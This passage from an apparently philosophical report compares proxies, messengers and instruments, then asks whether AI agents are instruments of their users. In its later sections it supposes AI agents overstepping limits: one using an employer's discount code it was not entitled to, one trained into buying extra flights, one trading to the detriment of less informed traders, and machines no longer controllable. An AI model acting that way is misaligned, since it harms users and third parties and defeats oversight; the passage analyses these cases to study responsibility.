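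Others find the comparison with tools more useful. *Proxies as extending agents*, a talk abstract from the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives the examples of a person who votes for a sick colleague, an agent who bids for a client at an auction and a spokesperson at a press conference. The speaker argues that in only some such cases has the person represented truly acted through the representative, and uses comparisons with tool use and shared agency to tell these cases from weaker forms of representation. The speaker also discusses what a proxy must do to keep the principal from being alienated from the act.

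These positions are compatible because they concern different questions. If a bidder stops at exactly the price her client would have stopped at, she extends his agency much as a good tool would, and he will recognize the bid as his. She may still have weighed every bid herself. How closely a proxy's choices match the principal's wishes affects how far the principal can identify with the result, but not whether the proxy made choices.

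### An order to kill

Garcia-Godinez argues that if Brian kills Scott on my orders, I have not killed Scott by proxy, though some people loosely say so. Authorization must be justified under the rules that govern the act, and the rules that govern killing forbid it. Rules that let one person authorize another to do something unauthorized would contradict themselves. So I could not have authorized Brian, and without authorization he is not my proxy. I am still not innocent, because I can be complicit in a wrong without being the principal in a proxy relationship.

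One objection is that some organizations run on exactly this kind of authorization. When a crime boss orders a rival's death, or the head of a government agency approves an assassination, everyone involved understands who has the power to give the order. Garcia-Godinez replies that this is only delegation, in which a chain of command or coercion assigns someone a task. The boss's authority is recognized only within the criminal world. He compares it to a board game in which one player authorizes another to buy a country for him, but does not own a country when the game ends.

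The comparison is less helpful than it looks. Buying depends on rules, so a purchase made in a game doesn't count outside it, but Scott is dead whatever the rules are. This difference suggests a better reason for the same verdict. On Ludwig's account, what a proxy does has a status function in dealings with others, as Ben's purchase does for the airline. Brian needed a gun and an opportunity, but he did not need anyone to accept that his shot counted as mine. Killing somebody does not normally depend on such acceptance, and neither does much lawful work. If Ana pays a student to mow her lawn, she has had it mowed but has not mowed it by proxy.

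Relying on the wrongness of the act also causes trouble for Garcia-Godinez's own examples of wrongs that principals commit through proxies, such as selling a house with a defect that both owner and estate agent know about, or the misinformation that the blood-testing company Theranos gave its investors. Suppose a company's directors write a false statement and instruct a spokesperson to read it out. If nobody can authorize a wrong, the company has not announced anything and the investors can complain only about the spokesperson, which can't be right.

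His distinction between power and permission suggests a solution. A company has the power to make announcements, and it can misuse that power by announcing something false, alone or through a proxy. Ordinary people have no comparable power to kill that they could give to a proxy. When an executioner carries out a death sentence under a state's law, however, the killing does have an official status that depends on authorization, and people say that the state has executed the prisoner.

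Hobbes would treat Brian very differently. He held that if an actor is bound by an earlier covenant to obey an author, and the author commands him to do something against the law of nature, the author breaks that law and the actor does not. So if Brian had sworn to obey me, I alone would be responsible for the killing. Few people now would excuse Brian on that ground, since he knew what he was doing and could have refused.

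## Cases between instrument and proxy

An intermediary can be an agent without acting in anyone's name. Brian knew what he was doing when he shot Scott, so he was not a mere weapon, but following an order did not make him a proxy. An object can also commit someone to something without being an agent. If a shop puts up a notice promising refunds within thirty days, the shop owes those refunds.

It helps to ask separately whether an intermediary is an agent and whether what it does counts, by authorization, as the principal's act. The two questions are independent, so there are four possible combinations of answers.

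| | Counts by authorization as the principal's act | Does not count in this way |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | An attorney who signs a contract for a client | A nurse who injects a patient with poison, thinking it is a painkiller |
| Not an agent | A vending machine that sells a company's drinks, or a notice that commits the company | A hammer |

The nurse's square also includes people who are nobody's instruments. Edlich and Vandieken mention someone who campaigns for a friend running for office. He acts for his friend's sake and knows exactly what he is doing, but she has given him no power to speak for her. Like Ana's brother when he buys her a surprise ticket, he is helping without being an instrument or a proxy.

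### Notices and vending machines

Besides spokespersons, Ludwig (2020), in *What are Group Speech Acts?*, lists press releases, website postings and notices on a board as ways for a group to speak. Ludwig adds that authorized people make or direct these postings, though they usually stay out of sight. The tenants in Ana's building could have refused the rent increase by having Inês tape a letter to the landlord's door. The letter would have had a status function but not a status role, because it has no agency to exercise, and Inês would still have been the proxy.

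One act can involve both an instrument and a proxy. In *Group speakers*, Paterson (2019) imagines stranded tourists who leave a few of their party to signal for rescue while the others look for food. Those who stay write "We Need Help" in the sand. The call for help comes from the whole party, although the others may not know what their companions wrote or that they wrote it in sand.

Something without beliefs can commit people to a claim, because an announcement does not depend on anyone's believing it. Ludwig imagines a book club that wants a central, comfortable and quiet meeting place and agrees to vote on each requirement separately. The members form three equal blocs, each of which thinks a certain café fails a different requirement. Each requirement still gets a two-thirds majority, so the club's official position is that the café is suitable, though no member thinks so. A notice of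 this position commits the club to act as if the café were suitable.

When Ana buys a can of lemonade from a vending machine at three in the morning, the company has sold it to her, even though all its staff are asleep and nobody there made a decision about that sale. In a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning explained that the owner of an automatic ticket machine, not the machine, makes the offer by holding it out as ready to take money. The customer accepts by putting money in, and protesting to the machine has no effect.

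Suppose the machine drops two cans for the price of one. The company offered one can per payment, so it has not sold the second. A shop assistant who gave Ana two cans for the price of one without permission would also be departing from what the company wanted, but he would be exceeding a power the company had given him. The company gave the machine no power. The machine is only part of a procedure that the company's staff set up and its customers follow. The later question of how courts treat contracting software starts from cases like this.

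### Messengers and representatives

On Ludwig's account Inês and Ben are both proxies, but German lawyers would probably classify them differently. They would treat Inês as a messenger (*Bote*), who transmits another person's declaration, because she delivered a decision that the tenants had already made. Ben decided on a flight, so he would count as a representative (*Stellvertreter*), who makes his own declaration in the principal's name. The classification depends on how the intermediary appears to the person who receives the declaration.

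Paterson uses three terms from the sociologist Erving Goffman. The animator utters the words, the author decides what to say, and the principal is the party whose speech act it is. A messenger is only an animator, whereas a representative is usually also an author.

The distinction affects whose mistakes and whose knowledge matter. Suppose Ana sends a neighbour's young son to tell a man that she will pay €90 for his bicycle, and the boy says €190. Under the German Civil Code, she can rescind the declaration as if she had misspoken herself, but she must compensate the seller for what he lost by relying on it. Suppose instead that she sends Ben, with authority to agree on a price, and he notices a crack in the frame but buys the bicycle anyway. Ana cannot complain about the crack afterwards, even if Ben never told her, because her representative's knowledge counts as hers. She could still complain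 if she had sent the boy and only he had noticed the crack.

Ana cannot exploit this rule by sending someone who doesn't know about a defect. If she knew about the crack and told Ben to buy that particular bicycle, she could not rely on the fact that he hadn't seen it. The more closely she directs him, the more her own knowledge matters.

A representative also needs some legal capacity, which in Germany begins at age seven. A messenger needs none, so even a younger child can be one. German law students learn this rule as a rhyme.

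Friedrich Carl von Savigny, a leading German jurist of the nineteenth century, saw no deep difference between a messenger and a representative. He thought the will behind a contract was always the principal's, and that a representative merely conveyed it as a messenger does, but with more options to choose from. The drafters of the German Civil Code disagreed, and Paterson's argument supports their view, although it is about speech rather than contracts.

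Paterson considers a negotiator whose union plans to accept any offer that meets all its demands. Such an offer arrives, and the negotiator accepts it. The union's own intention did not produce the acceptance, because planning to do something in certain circumstances is not doing it when they arise. Someone who plans to carry an umbrella whenever rain is forecast can still leave it at home. The negotiator tells the employer that the union accepts, not what it would accept, since revealing that would ruin her bargaining position. Paterson argues that the intention to communicate the acceptance is the negotiator's, although the acceptance is the union's.

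Ludwig holds that if Jim asks someone to say hello for him on the telephone, that person is briefly Jim's proxy. This seems right for an adult who agrees to pass on the greeting and could have declined. It seems wrong for a toddler who arrives with a note pinned to his coat, since he has accepted no role and only carries the note. Some messengers are proxies even though they have no say over the message, while others are closer to instruments, a distinction Ludwig does not make.

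### Innocent agents

Suppose a doctor who wants a patient dead fills a syringe with poison and tells a nurse it is a painkiller, and she injects it. English criminal lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent and treat the doctor as the killer, not as someone who helped her kill. The German Criminal Code likewise provides that a person can commit an offence "through another", which German lawyers call indirect perpetration.

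The nurse chose to give the injection, but she did not know what was in it. The doctor used her as an instrument, because no free and informed choice to poison the patient came between what he did and the death. She was still an agent, and in Davidson's terms she also poisoned the patient, though her act was not intentional under that description. The doctor is the killer because of what he caused and intended, whether or not anyone accepted her act as his.

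In an English case of 1840, Catherine Michael gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, and told her it was medicine for Michael's baby. The nurse thought the baby needed no medicine and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld Michael's conviction for murder, even though the nurse's decision had stopped the plan and it was completed by a child who did not understand what he was doing. Like the man who chokes on a poisoned pill, the baby died from the means the killer chose, but not quite in the way she planned.

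An intermediary can know what he is doing without realizing that it is wrong. In 1988 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which several people had convinced a gullible police officer that a demonic "Cat King" would kill millions unless he sacrificed a particular woman. He stabbed her, and she survived. He knew that he was trying to kill someone, and the court held him guilty of attempted murder because he could have realized that this was wrong. It also held the people who had deceived him guilty as indirect perpetrators. So one person can use another as an instrument, at least in the criminal-law sense, while the other remains responsible for his own actions.

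Some offences cannot be committed through an innocent person, because the offender must do the act personally. If a man falsely tells a woman that her husband is dead and she remarries, he has not committed bigamy through her, since he has not married anyone. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor signalled to his driver that it was safe to reverse, and the bus hit two people. The court quashed the conductor's conviction for helping the driver to drive carelessly, since the driver had not been careless in trusting the signal and the conductor had not been driving.

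### A trained dog

A shepherd sends her dog to bring sheep down from a hill. The dog sees where the sheep are, goes round behind them and cuts off a ewe that breaks away. The dog does more than respond mechanically, and many philosophers would call it a minimal agent, meaning a system that pursues goals based on representations but cannot be morally responsible for what it does.

An agent can make choices and still be an instrument, as when a shepherd uses a dog to gather her flock. The dog's choices do not disqualify it because they are not informed in the relevant way. It may understand that the sheep are to go downhill, but it does not know that the shepherd means to sell them, and it cannot consider whether she should. If she set the dog on a trespasser, a court would treat the bite as her assault.

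The "with" test gives no clear result here. In "She gathered the sheep with her dog", the dog could be an instrument, as in "with a knife", or a companion, as in "with her brother". A shepherd who talks about her dog as a partner may mean that literally.

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey an order to step into the road when a car is coming. A guide dog therefore has more discretion than Inês had over the tenants' message, but it is not a proxy, because it does not act in its owner's name.

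Suppose Ana arranges with an auctioneer that each time her dog barks, her bid goes up by €10. The dog is an agent, and by arrangement its bark counts as Ana's bid, so the answer to both of the table's questions is yes, as it is for the attorney. But the dog is not a proxy, because an agent is a proxy only if it fulfils its function by exercising its agency in that role. Ludwig distinguishes status functions from status roles. In a game of chess with people for pieces, someone who stands on the board as the white king has a status function but not a status role, because the game does not require him to exercise his agency. Similarly, the dog is not bidding when it barks, and the arrangement would work just as well with a doorbell.

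### Orders

Employees and soldiers under orders usually understand what they are doing, but someone else has decided that they should do it. In *Authority, cooperation, and accountability*, Bazargan-Forward (2022) asks how to hold an individual employee or soldier accountable for wrongs that many people commit together. He divides agency into deliberating (deciding what to do) and executing (carrying out the decision), and argues that different people can do each.

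*Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (Blomberg 2024) discusses an example from Bazargan-Forward in which an athlete, Contender, hires a man, Goon, to maim her rival, Victim, before an Olympic competition. Goon promises to do it and does. According to Bazargan-Forward, the promise gives Goon a "protected reason", which is a reason to maim Victim together with a reason to disregard most considerations against it. Contender's role is now to reason about what Goon should do, and Goon's role is to carry out her conclusion. Contender wants Victim maimed because Victim stands between her and the gold medal, and this reason therefore gives Goon's action its purpose, even if he knows nothing about the medal. Bazargan-Forward's chapter *Establishing a Division of Agential Labor* argues that requests can also divide agency in this way, although, unlike promises, they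 do not bind anyone.

The view explains why Victim would want to know Contender's reasons, and not only Goon's, to understand why she was maimed. But Bazargan-Forward holds that Goon's action has Contender's purpose whatever Goon's own motives are. If Goon forgot his promise and happened to maim Victim over an insult in the street, his action would still have had the purpose of helping Contender to win. If Contender learned that Victim's life would be in danger at the competition, and now wanted her injured to save her, the purpose of Goon's action would change at once, even if Contender could no longer reach him.

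Blomberg rejects both conclusions. He describes someone who decides to go to the gym to sleep better, forgets the decision, and then goes because a poster has made him want a muscular stomach. This person does what he decided to do, but he is not exercising to improve his sleep. Likewise, Goon maims Victim for Contender's purpose only if her instructions lead him to do it. She also cannot change that purpose once her influence has ended. Similarly, someone who throws a stone at a neighbour's window out of spite, and sees while it is in the air that the kitchen is on fire, cannot turn his throw into a warning.

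Blomberg's own explanation uses an instrument. If you telephone a friend at 5:30 to wake him for a train, you give the buzzing of his phone the purpose of waking him. Blomberg says Contender likewise gives a function to Goon's planning and acting. This explains how the attack can serve her purpose without her having any special power to determine it from a distance. The comparison does not make Goon an instrument, because the phone has no reasons for buzzing, while Goon may be acting for the fee. *Divided agency, manipulation, and regret* raises a related problem for Bazargan-Forward's account, which is that the cases would be hard to make sense of if executing someone's decision meant literally acting on that person's reasons.

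The same goes for a soldier ordered to blow up a bridge to slow an enemy advance he has heard nothing about. The advance explains why the order was given, but he acts because of the order, or from loyalty, or from fear of his sergeant. German courts have accepted that someone can commit a crime through a person who is fully responsible for it. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice held members of East Germany's National Defence Council to be indirect perpetrators of killings at the border, although the guards who fired were guilty too. The court relied on the leaders' control over an organization that would carry out their orders whichever guard was on duty. Such control does not imply that a particular guard had no choice.

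### The living tool

Aristotle takes the idea of a human instrument much further. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he calls a slave a living tool, and a tool a lifeless slave. In the *Politics* he compares the slave to a ship's lookout, who is a living instrument of the helmsman, while the rudder is a lifeless one. He says that if shuttles could weave by themselves, master craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves.

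The nurse is the doctor's instrument only for the poisoning, and only because she does not know about it. If she stops to check the patient's chart, she is nobody's instrument in doing so. Aristotle's slave, by contrast, is a tool for his master's life as a whole, even though he knows everything he needs to know. The work is the master's because of his power over the slave. A master who coerces a slave causes the result and deserves the blame for it, but the slave also acts. He understands an order, works out how to carry it out, and may do it badly on purpose.

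Aristotle's own remarks count against comparing slaves to tools. He says that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave, but can be friends with him as a human being. He also criticizes people who think masters should only command slaves and never reason with them, since he thinks slaves need admonition even more than children do. A tool such as a rudder cannot respond to admonition. Masters valued slaves because they could follow incomplete instructions, which only an agent can do. Calling a slave a tool mistakes how others treat him for what he is.

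### Marks that usually go together

Ben has accepted the role of Ana's agent, has discretion over the flight, and buys the ticket because she authorized him. He can also bind her to the airline and answer for his choices if she asks. A hammer has none of these features. Intermediaries that have some of them but not others are hard to classify as instruments or proxies.

Legal definitions of agency give most weight to the power to bind the principal. DeMott and Tan (2025) describe the agent as someone with power to affect the principal's legal relations. Leow, in *Understanding Agency* (2019), goes further and defines agency as a power to exercise at least one of the principal's own powers. The power to bind is distinct from discretion. A clerk whose employer tells her exactly which contract to sign can bind him, though her only choice is whether to obey. An English estate agent may decide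 how to advertise a house and whom to show it to, but usually has no power to sell it.

Someone can also have the power to bind a principal who never consented. Paterson distinguishes a major speaker, who willingly takes responsibility for what a proxy says, from a minor speaker, who acquires that responsibility without having authorized anyone. Suppose the law lets an unpopular king speak for a country whose citizens never accepted him, and he declares war. The country may then be at war, but only as a minor speaker. Its diplomats can sensibly try to keep the peace and its citizens can refuse to fight, which would be incoherent if they had chosen the war. On Ludwig's view, the king is not the citizens' proxy, just as a guardian is not a child's proxy.

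Authorization can even come after the act. In another of Paterson's examples, a woman leaves the table at a restaurant and her friend orders for her without being asked. When the woman returns, she can accept the order as if she had placed it herself, or she can find it presumptuous. Paterson calls this accommodation. The friend had no authority when she ordered, so authority cannot be why she did it, but if the woman accepts, the order becomes the woman's own.

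Conversely, someone may have authority and not act on it. Suppose Ana once gave her brother written authority to sell her car, and both have forgotten it. He now needs money and signs the car over to a dealer in her name, believing he is committing fraud. The dealer has reason to think the sale is valid, and a court might agree. But it would be strange to say that Ana sold her car through her brother, because his act matched her earlier decision without carrying it out.

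The ability to answer for an act distinguishes people from dogs and vending machines, but it doesn't distinguish proxies from other people. A nurse can explain that she gave an injection because she trusted the doctor. A messenger can answer for garbling a price, but not for the price itself. A proxy has to be able to explain what he did with the power he had, so he needs some understanding of whose power it was.

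### Proxies that extend the principal

Grace Paterson, who compared proxies with tools in the talk at the Czech Academy of Sciences, later published an article on the subject, "Spokespersons, Proxies, and the Problem of Acting for Others". Altner and Rachar (2024) summarize it in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on group agency. Paterson is interested in cases where the principal is responsible just as if she had acted herself. According to Paterson, this happens when the principal has authorized the proxy and the proxy acts coherently from the principal's perspective.

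Her earlier work suggests why coherence matters. People who make a promise are under rational pressure to keep their other plans consistent with it. Someone whose proxy makes the promise is under the same pressure, although she did not choose the words or the moment. If the promise fits her other aims, she can adopt it as she would a promise she had made herself. If a spokesperson commits her to something that undermines her plans, she may look for loopholes in her own promise.

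A lawyer can bind her client to a foolish contract, so coherence cannot be a condition for binding the principal. Paterson's condition is better understood as picking out proxies who do more than bind him. The client may feel that a bad contract is the lawyer's doing, but if she signs the contract he would have signed himself, he can regard it as his own work.

A good proxy resembles a good tool in that both let people attend to the task itself. A carpenter stops noticing a good chisel and attends to the wood, and a client with a good lawyer can attend to the deal. But a chisel fits the carpenter's purposes because its maker shaped it that way, and it cuts the same way if those purposes change, whereas a proxy has to keep track of the client's purposes. If Ana tells Ben to buy a ticket to Oslo for a meeting, and he hears on the news that the meeting has moved to Bergen, he would be a better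 extension of her if he called her before buying the ticket than if he followed her instructions to the letter.

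## The case for treating AI agents as instruments

An AI agent with access to the news could also learn that Ana's meeting has moved to Bergen and message her before buying the ticket to Oslo. That makes it more adaptable than a chisel, but a sheepdog is also more adaptable than a chisel and can still be an instrument. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Sebastian Köhler have disagreed about whether machines that pursue goals are more like partners or working animals. Between them they discuss self-driving cars, military robots and a program that plays the board game Go, but not software that books trips.

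### Acting together

Some philosophers worry that self-driving cars and autonomous weapons act so independently that no human can fairly be held responsible for what they do. Nyholm (2017) replies in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that these machines do act, but not on their own.

Nyholm starts with what such machines can do. His example of a very simple agent, taken from Philip Pettit, is a robot that looks around a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. It pursues a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings. A more advanced agent also follows rules, as players do in a sport. If an authority, such as a referee, can also stop the agent or take control, Nyholm calls its agency supervised and deferential. A responsible agent can also understand criticism of its actions and either defend them or change them.

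On this scale, a self-driving car has supervised agency. It uses its sensors to reach a destination, follows the traffic rules, and defers to a person in the car or to engineers who update its software. It does not have responsible agency, because it cannot discuss the reasons for its actions.

Nyholm then compares two children to argue that the car acts together with people. One plays with her toys while her parents keep an eye on her. She is acting alone, because playing was her own idea. The other rakes leaves because a parent told her to, and the parent checks that she does it properly. In Nyholm's view, she and the parent are acting together, even if she does most of the work, because she is serving a goal that the parent set. Likewise, the traveller sets the car's goal of going to the grocery store, and designers and lawmakers set its goals about safety and traffic.

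To decide who is responsible, he imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea and is under the adult's supervision. We hold the adult responsible. By analogy, a traveller who is ready to take over from the car is responsible for how it drives, and if the manufacturer monitors and updates the car, its engineers are responsible. Companies have taken both positions. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus in 2016, Google accepted some of the responsibility. After a fatal crash that year, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible".

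Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts most of this. He relies on functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a goal because of the causal role it plays in a system. On this view, a system counts as an agent if it represents its environment, has states that specify how the environment should be, and acts to make the environment match them. The Go program AlphaGoZero represents the board, aims at winning, and makes moves that tend to lead there, so it counts as an agent. Köhler assumes, without argument, that such systems are only minimal agents.

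Köhler denies that supervising a machine amounts to acting together with it. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not going for a walk together. Philosophers generally agree that the strangers lack a shared intention, but disagree about what a shared intention is. For Margaret Gilbert it involves obligations to each other, which on Köhler's reading only moral agents can have. For John Searle it is a basic biological phenomenon, so a computer could not have one. On Michael Bratman's account, which is the most favourable to Nyholm, Ana and Ben share an intention to go for a walk if each intends that they walk, each intends to do it because of both their intentions and in a way that fits both their plans, and all this is common knowledge between them.

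A self-driving car does not need to meet even these conditions. It might intend to drive to an address while its passenger intends to use it to get home. The car would do its job just as well without either of them intending that *they* drive home. Köhler also considers Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's account to groups with a chain of command, in which subordinates adopt their superiors' orders as parts of their own plans. The extension does not cover the car and its passenger either, because it keeps Bratman's condition that each member intend the joint activity. Shapiro prefers a weaker account, which requires only that the members accept a shared plan, but Köhler replies that the car and its passenger need not do even that.

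The objection also applies to the leaf-raking example. If the child only intends to finish quickly so she can return to her toys, then on Bratman's account she isn't raking *with* her parent. She lacks the required intention even though someone else set her goal and is watching her. However, Köhler's argument shows only that supervised agency is not enough for acting together. He allows that someone could build a machine with the right intentions.

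*AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* may offer another reason to treat a person and a machine as partners. It argues that we should judge the joint activity, because actions that are right in themselves can have a bad result in combination, especially when neither party monitors the other. Suppose Ana assumes that her AI agent will check her calendar, while the program treats the date she typed as final. She might miss a wedding although neither step was unreasonable. This is a good reason to examine how the two fit together, but a bad combination does not require two partners. Pilots and autopilots have the same problem when a pilot is mistaken about which mode the autopilot is in.

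### Using an agent as an instrument

Köhler proposes instead that people use AI agents as instruments, and that a minimal agent can be an instrument. People use animals this way when they ride horses, search luggage with dogs and keep cats to control mice. When something goes wrong in these cases, we already know how to ask who is responsible.

Someone who trains and sells police dogs has to train them well enough for the job, make sure that a handler can control them, and warn buyers about the risks. A handler has to know those risks, keep the dog away from bystanders, and not treat it in ways that make it more dangerous. Whoever neglects these duties is responsible if the dog bites someone. Köhler thinks that similar duties apply to people who design and use AI, and that these should be stricter, since designers have more control over a program than breeders have over a dog.

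He argues that the agency of the instrument makes no difference. Suppose someone can achieve a goal with either a dog or a machine that works partly by chance, and each carries a 5 percent risk of hurting a bystander. Using the dog seems just as wrong as using the machine. He applies this even to the bank robbery, where he thinks the adult uses the child as an instrument. The child has goals of her own, so the adult controls her less than a driver controls a self-driving car, but the adult is still the one responsible.

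This explains who must answer for harm better than it explains what an instrument is, because duties of care also apply to people who act through others who are not instruments. An employer who hires a lorry driver without checking his licence neglects such a duty and may be partly responsible if he crashes. But the driver is not her instrument, because he makes free and informed choices at the wheel. The analogy with animals therefore shows that an agent can be an instrument, but to show that AI agents are instruments, one must also show that they do not make such choices.

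### Longer tasks and less supervision

Nyholm's argument depends on supervision, and an AI agent that works for hours gets less of it than a car with someone at the wheel. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a professor whose AI agent handles her correspondence, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and turning down requests dozens of times an hour. If she checked every message, she might as well write them herself, but if she looked only at monthly totals, she would miss a curt reply to a student or a hint about unpublished results.

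Baum and colleagues propose that the professor exercise most of her control in advance, by writing down rules, values and limits, and the conditions under which the program must ask her. Afterwards she would inspect what it had done and revise the rules. The proposal resembles how managers delegate, but Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and can correct him in conversation. Talking to an AI agent is not guaranteed to change its underlying dispositions, so the professor has to spell out much that a human secretary would pick up at work.

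Such a program might still technically meet Nyholm's definition, because the professor can switch it off. But the leaf-raking looked like something parent and child did together because the parent was there, watching and correcting. A parent who leaves a list of rules in the morning and looks at the garden in the evening has given the child a job to do alone. So the longer an AI agent works by itself, the less plausible it is that its user is acting *with* it.

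This is less of a problem for Köhler's view. He also describes the machines as supervised, but someone can use a timer or a trap without supervising it, and most of the duties he lists concern what people do before the dog or the program starts work.

His comparison with animals is more of a problem. A sheepdog can be an instrument although it makes choices, because it doesn't know what the shepherd is planning or why. An AI agent that writes to decline an invitation on the professor's behalf may have her reasons in its instructions and may mention them in the letter. If the dog is an instrument because it lacks this information, the AI agent looks less like one.

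Köhler could answer that only a moral agent's choice can come between a user and a result in the relevant way. He counts the child with the gun as the adult's instrument even though she may know quite well what a bank robbery is. No amount of information or planning would then disqualify an AI agent as an instrument, so long as it could not be responsible for what it did. His case would hold for today's AI agents, but it would depend almost entirely on his assumption about moral agency.

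### Five levels of autonomy

A program might seem to be an instrument while its user is closely involved and to become something else when she steps back. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a scale for testing this idea. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an AI agent to work without its user's involvement, and it distinguishes five levels by the user's role. Its example is a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The levels might look like this when applied to Ana's flight.

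| Level | User's role | What the user can do | Ana's flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs everything; the program helps on request | Ana chooses and pays, and asks the program to look up fares |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Ana and the program divide up the search, and she can finish the booking herself |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, but cannot take over directly | The program plans the trip and asks whether she minds changing planes |
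| 4 | Approver | Signs off important steps and removes obstacles | The program picks the 10:40 and asks her to confirm the payment |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can switch the program off | The ticket arrives in her inbox |

The levels in the table differ in what Ana does intentionally. She intentionally books the 10:40 at level 1 but not at level 5. At level 4 it depends on how she approves. If she reads the confirmation, she books the 10:40 intentionally. If she clicks "yes" out of habit, which Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping, all she does intentionally is accept whatever the program found.

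None of this shows that instrument use ends at some level of autonomy. A boiler timer runs overnight without supervision and is still an instrument. Feng and colleagues describe a program that can only use a calculator but runs in the background without supervision. They give it a high level of autonomy and little agency, because it can do so little. Autonomy in their sense is a design choice that a developer can vary without changing the model or its tools.

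A low level on the scale also doesn't show that something is an instrument. Suppose Ana treated Ben as a level 1 assistant, and he only looked up fares when she asked. He would still be a person making choices about what to tell her. If a program makes free and informed choices at level 5, it probably also makes them at level 1, though they would matter less there. The levels measure how often something has to ask, but whether it is an instrument depends on what it is doing when it picks a flight.

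On this scale, Nyholm's idea of acting together seems most plausible at level 2, where the user and the program divide the work, report problems to each other and revise a common plan. This looks a lot like what Bratman describes, although a program could do it all without intending that *they* finish the report. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for harm, uses Bratman's theory to explain why courts should look at who controlled, authorized and relied on what, without claiming that AI systems are co-agents in the full sense. It argues that the planning relationships between users and AI agents are similar enough to those between people for existing legal doctrines to work, and that logs of their interactions can make these relationships visible.

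*Behind the Paper*, a post on the origins of its author's article about "co-agency", rejects the images of AI as a tool and as an autonomous actor. It proposes looking at who takes the initiative, how wide the scope for decisions is, how oversight works, and who bears responsibility. These are useful questions about any arrangement. But a person can give wide scope to a random number generator and very little to a lawyer, so the answers do not show that there is a third kind of intermediary besides instruments and proxy agents.

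### When the program's picks feel like one's own

Another argument for the instrument view is that a good AI agent becomes part of how its user acts. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an undated draft by anonymous authors, builds on an argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a notebook can be part of the memory of someone with dementia if he always has it with him and trusts what is written in it. The draft extends the idea from memory to the will, arguing that a user experiences a program's actions as her own if it has learned her preferences well enough, she endorses what it does without much thought, and its actions seem to be what she would have done.

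The draft calls this state "Proxy Agency", but it is nearly the opposite of having a proxy in the sense of this report. A principal knows that her proxy is someone else, whereas the user in the draft feels that she is acting *as* the program, much as a typist feels that she is writing, not commanding her fingers. The explanation is that people feel more in control when a choice comes easily. The draft cites an experiment in which participants reported a stronger sense of control over actions when an earlier cue had matched those actions, even though their movements were no different. The draft's claim that a well-personalized AI agent would have a similar effect is so far only a prediction.

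They think the effect would be dangerous. In their main example, an investor's AI agent has learned from three years of her transactions. It begins to profit from thinly traded securities in a way that disadvantages less informed traders. She may see the trades on her screen, but they look like her own sensible strategy, so she does not stop them. Showing her more information might not help, because she already has the information but does not think the trades need checking.

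The feeling is partly correct. If the program is her instrument, the trades are her own actions, and she has unintentionally disadvantaged the other traders. But the feeling obscures how little she decided. She approved a way of investing, and the program's training and the state of the market determined the rest.

The feeling also cannot show that the program is an instrument. Someone may read a letter that her secretary of twenty years wrote and feel that it is entirely her own, but the secretary is still a proxy. The draft claims only to describe an experience, and it says that a person's experience of authorship can differ from her actual control.

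### Unforeseen means and unwanted aims

An AI agent may reach its goal by steps that neither its user nor its developer foresaw. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that the commander of an autonomous weapon cannot be responsible for what it does, because his orders do not fully determine its actions. Nyholm replies that unpredictability is not enough to remove responsibility. If someone knowingly uses dangerous equipment that works by a randomizing algorithm, we hold her responsible for the harm it does.

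Köhler also distinguishes two kinds of unpredictability. Some programs' behavior cannot be predicted at all, which is harmless in a chess program but would make deploying an armed robot reckless. Other systems, such as a well-tested car, are reliable, but nobody can rule out a harmful failure. Users who knowingly run such a risk are often responsible if the harm occurs. If the risk was low and everyone took proper care, Köhler calls the harm an accident for which nobody is responsible, as with any other tool, and he denies that this leaves a responsibility gap.

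The chess program, however, is a misleading guide to AI agents. Its moves may be surprising, but they are harmless because the program can only move pieces on a board. An AI agent with an email account and a payment card can surprise its user in many more ways, unless its developer limits what it can do.

Suppose Ana's AI agent finds no fare under €300, comes across her employer's discount code in an old email, and uses it to buy her a seat. She is not entitled to use the code for private trips. If Ben had done this, he would have misused the code himself. If the program is an instrument, only Ana could have misused the code, so either she did so without knowing it or nobody did. Davidson's theory favours saying that she did, since she started the program intentionally. This seems harsh, but it leaves open how much she is to blame. Köhler can say that this depends on whether she should have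 known that the program might do such a thing.

A harder case is a program that pursues something other than what its user asked for. In the mildest version, it fails to serve the user's wider plans. Baum and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that responds correctly to every reason to brake or merge but not to its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Such a car is a poor instrument, like a saw that cuts crookedly, but the driver still uses it to get home.

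Now suppose a program's training has left it with a tendency to collect air miles, and it books Ana on three extra flights. She wanted a seat to Oslo and used the program to get it, so it was her instrument for that. She did not use it to buy the extra flights, just as a shepherd is not hunting with his dog when it leaves the flock to chase a hare. Ana or the developer may still be responsible for the extra purchases if either should have prevented them.

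The two theories differ about the extreme case where people can no longer control or stop a machine. Nyholm says that the machine is then no longer acting together with anyone, and that there may be a real responsibility gap. On Köhler's account, the harm would be an accident unless whoever released the machine had been careless. The machine is not a proxy on either account, because nobody authorized it to do what it is doing.

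### Whose instrument?

A hammer has one user at a time, but an AI agent usually has a user, a developer who trains the model, and a deployer, such as a travel company, that builds a service on it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls the developer a third person in the room, who is not part of the traditional relation between a principal and an agent.

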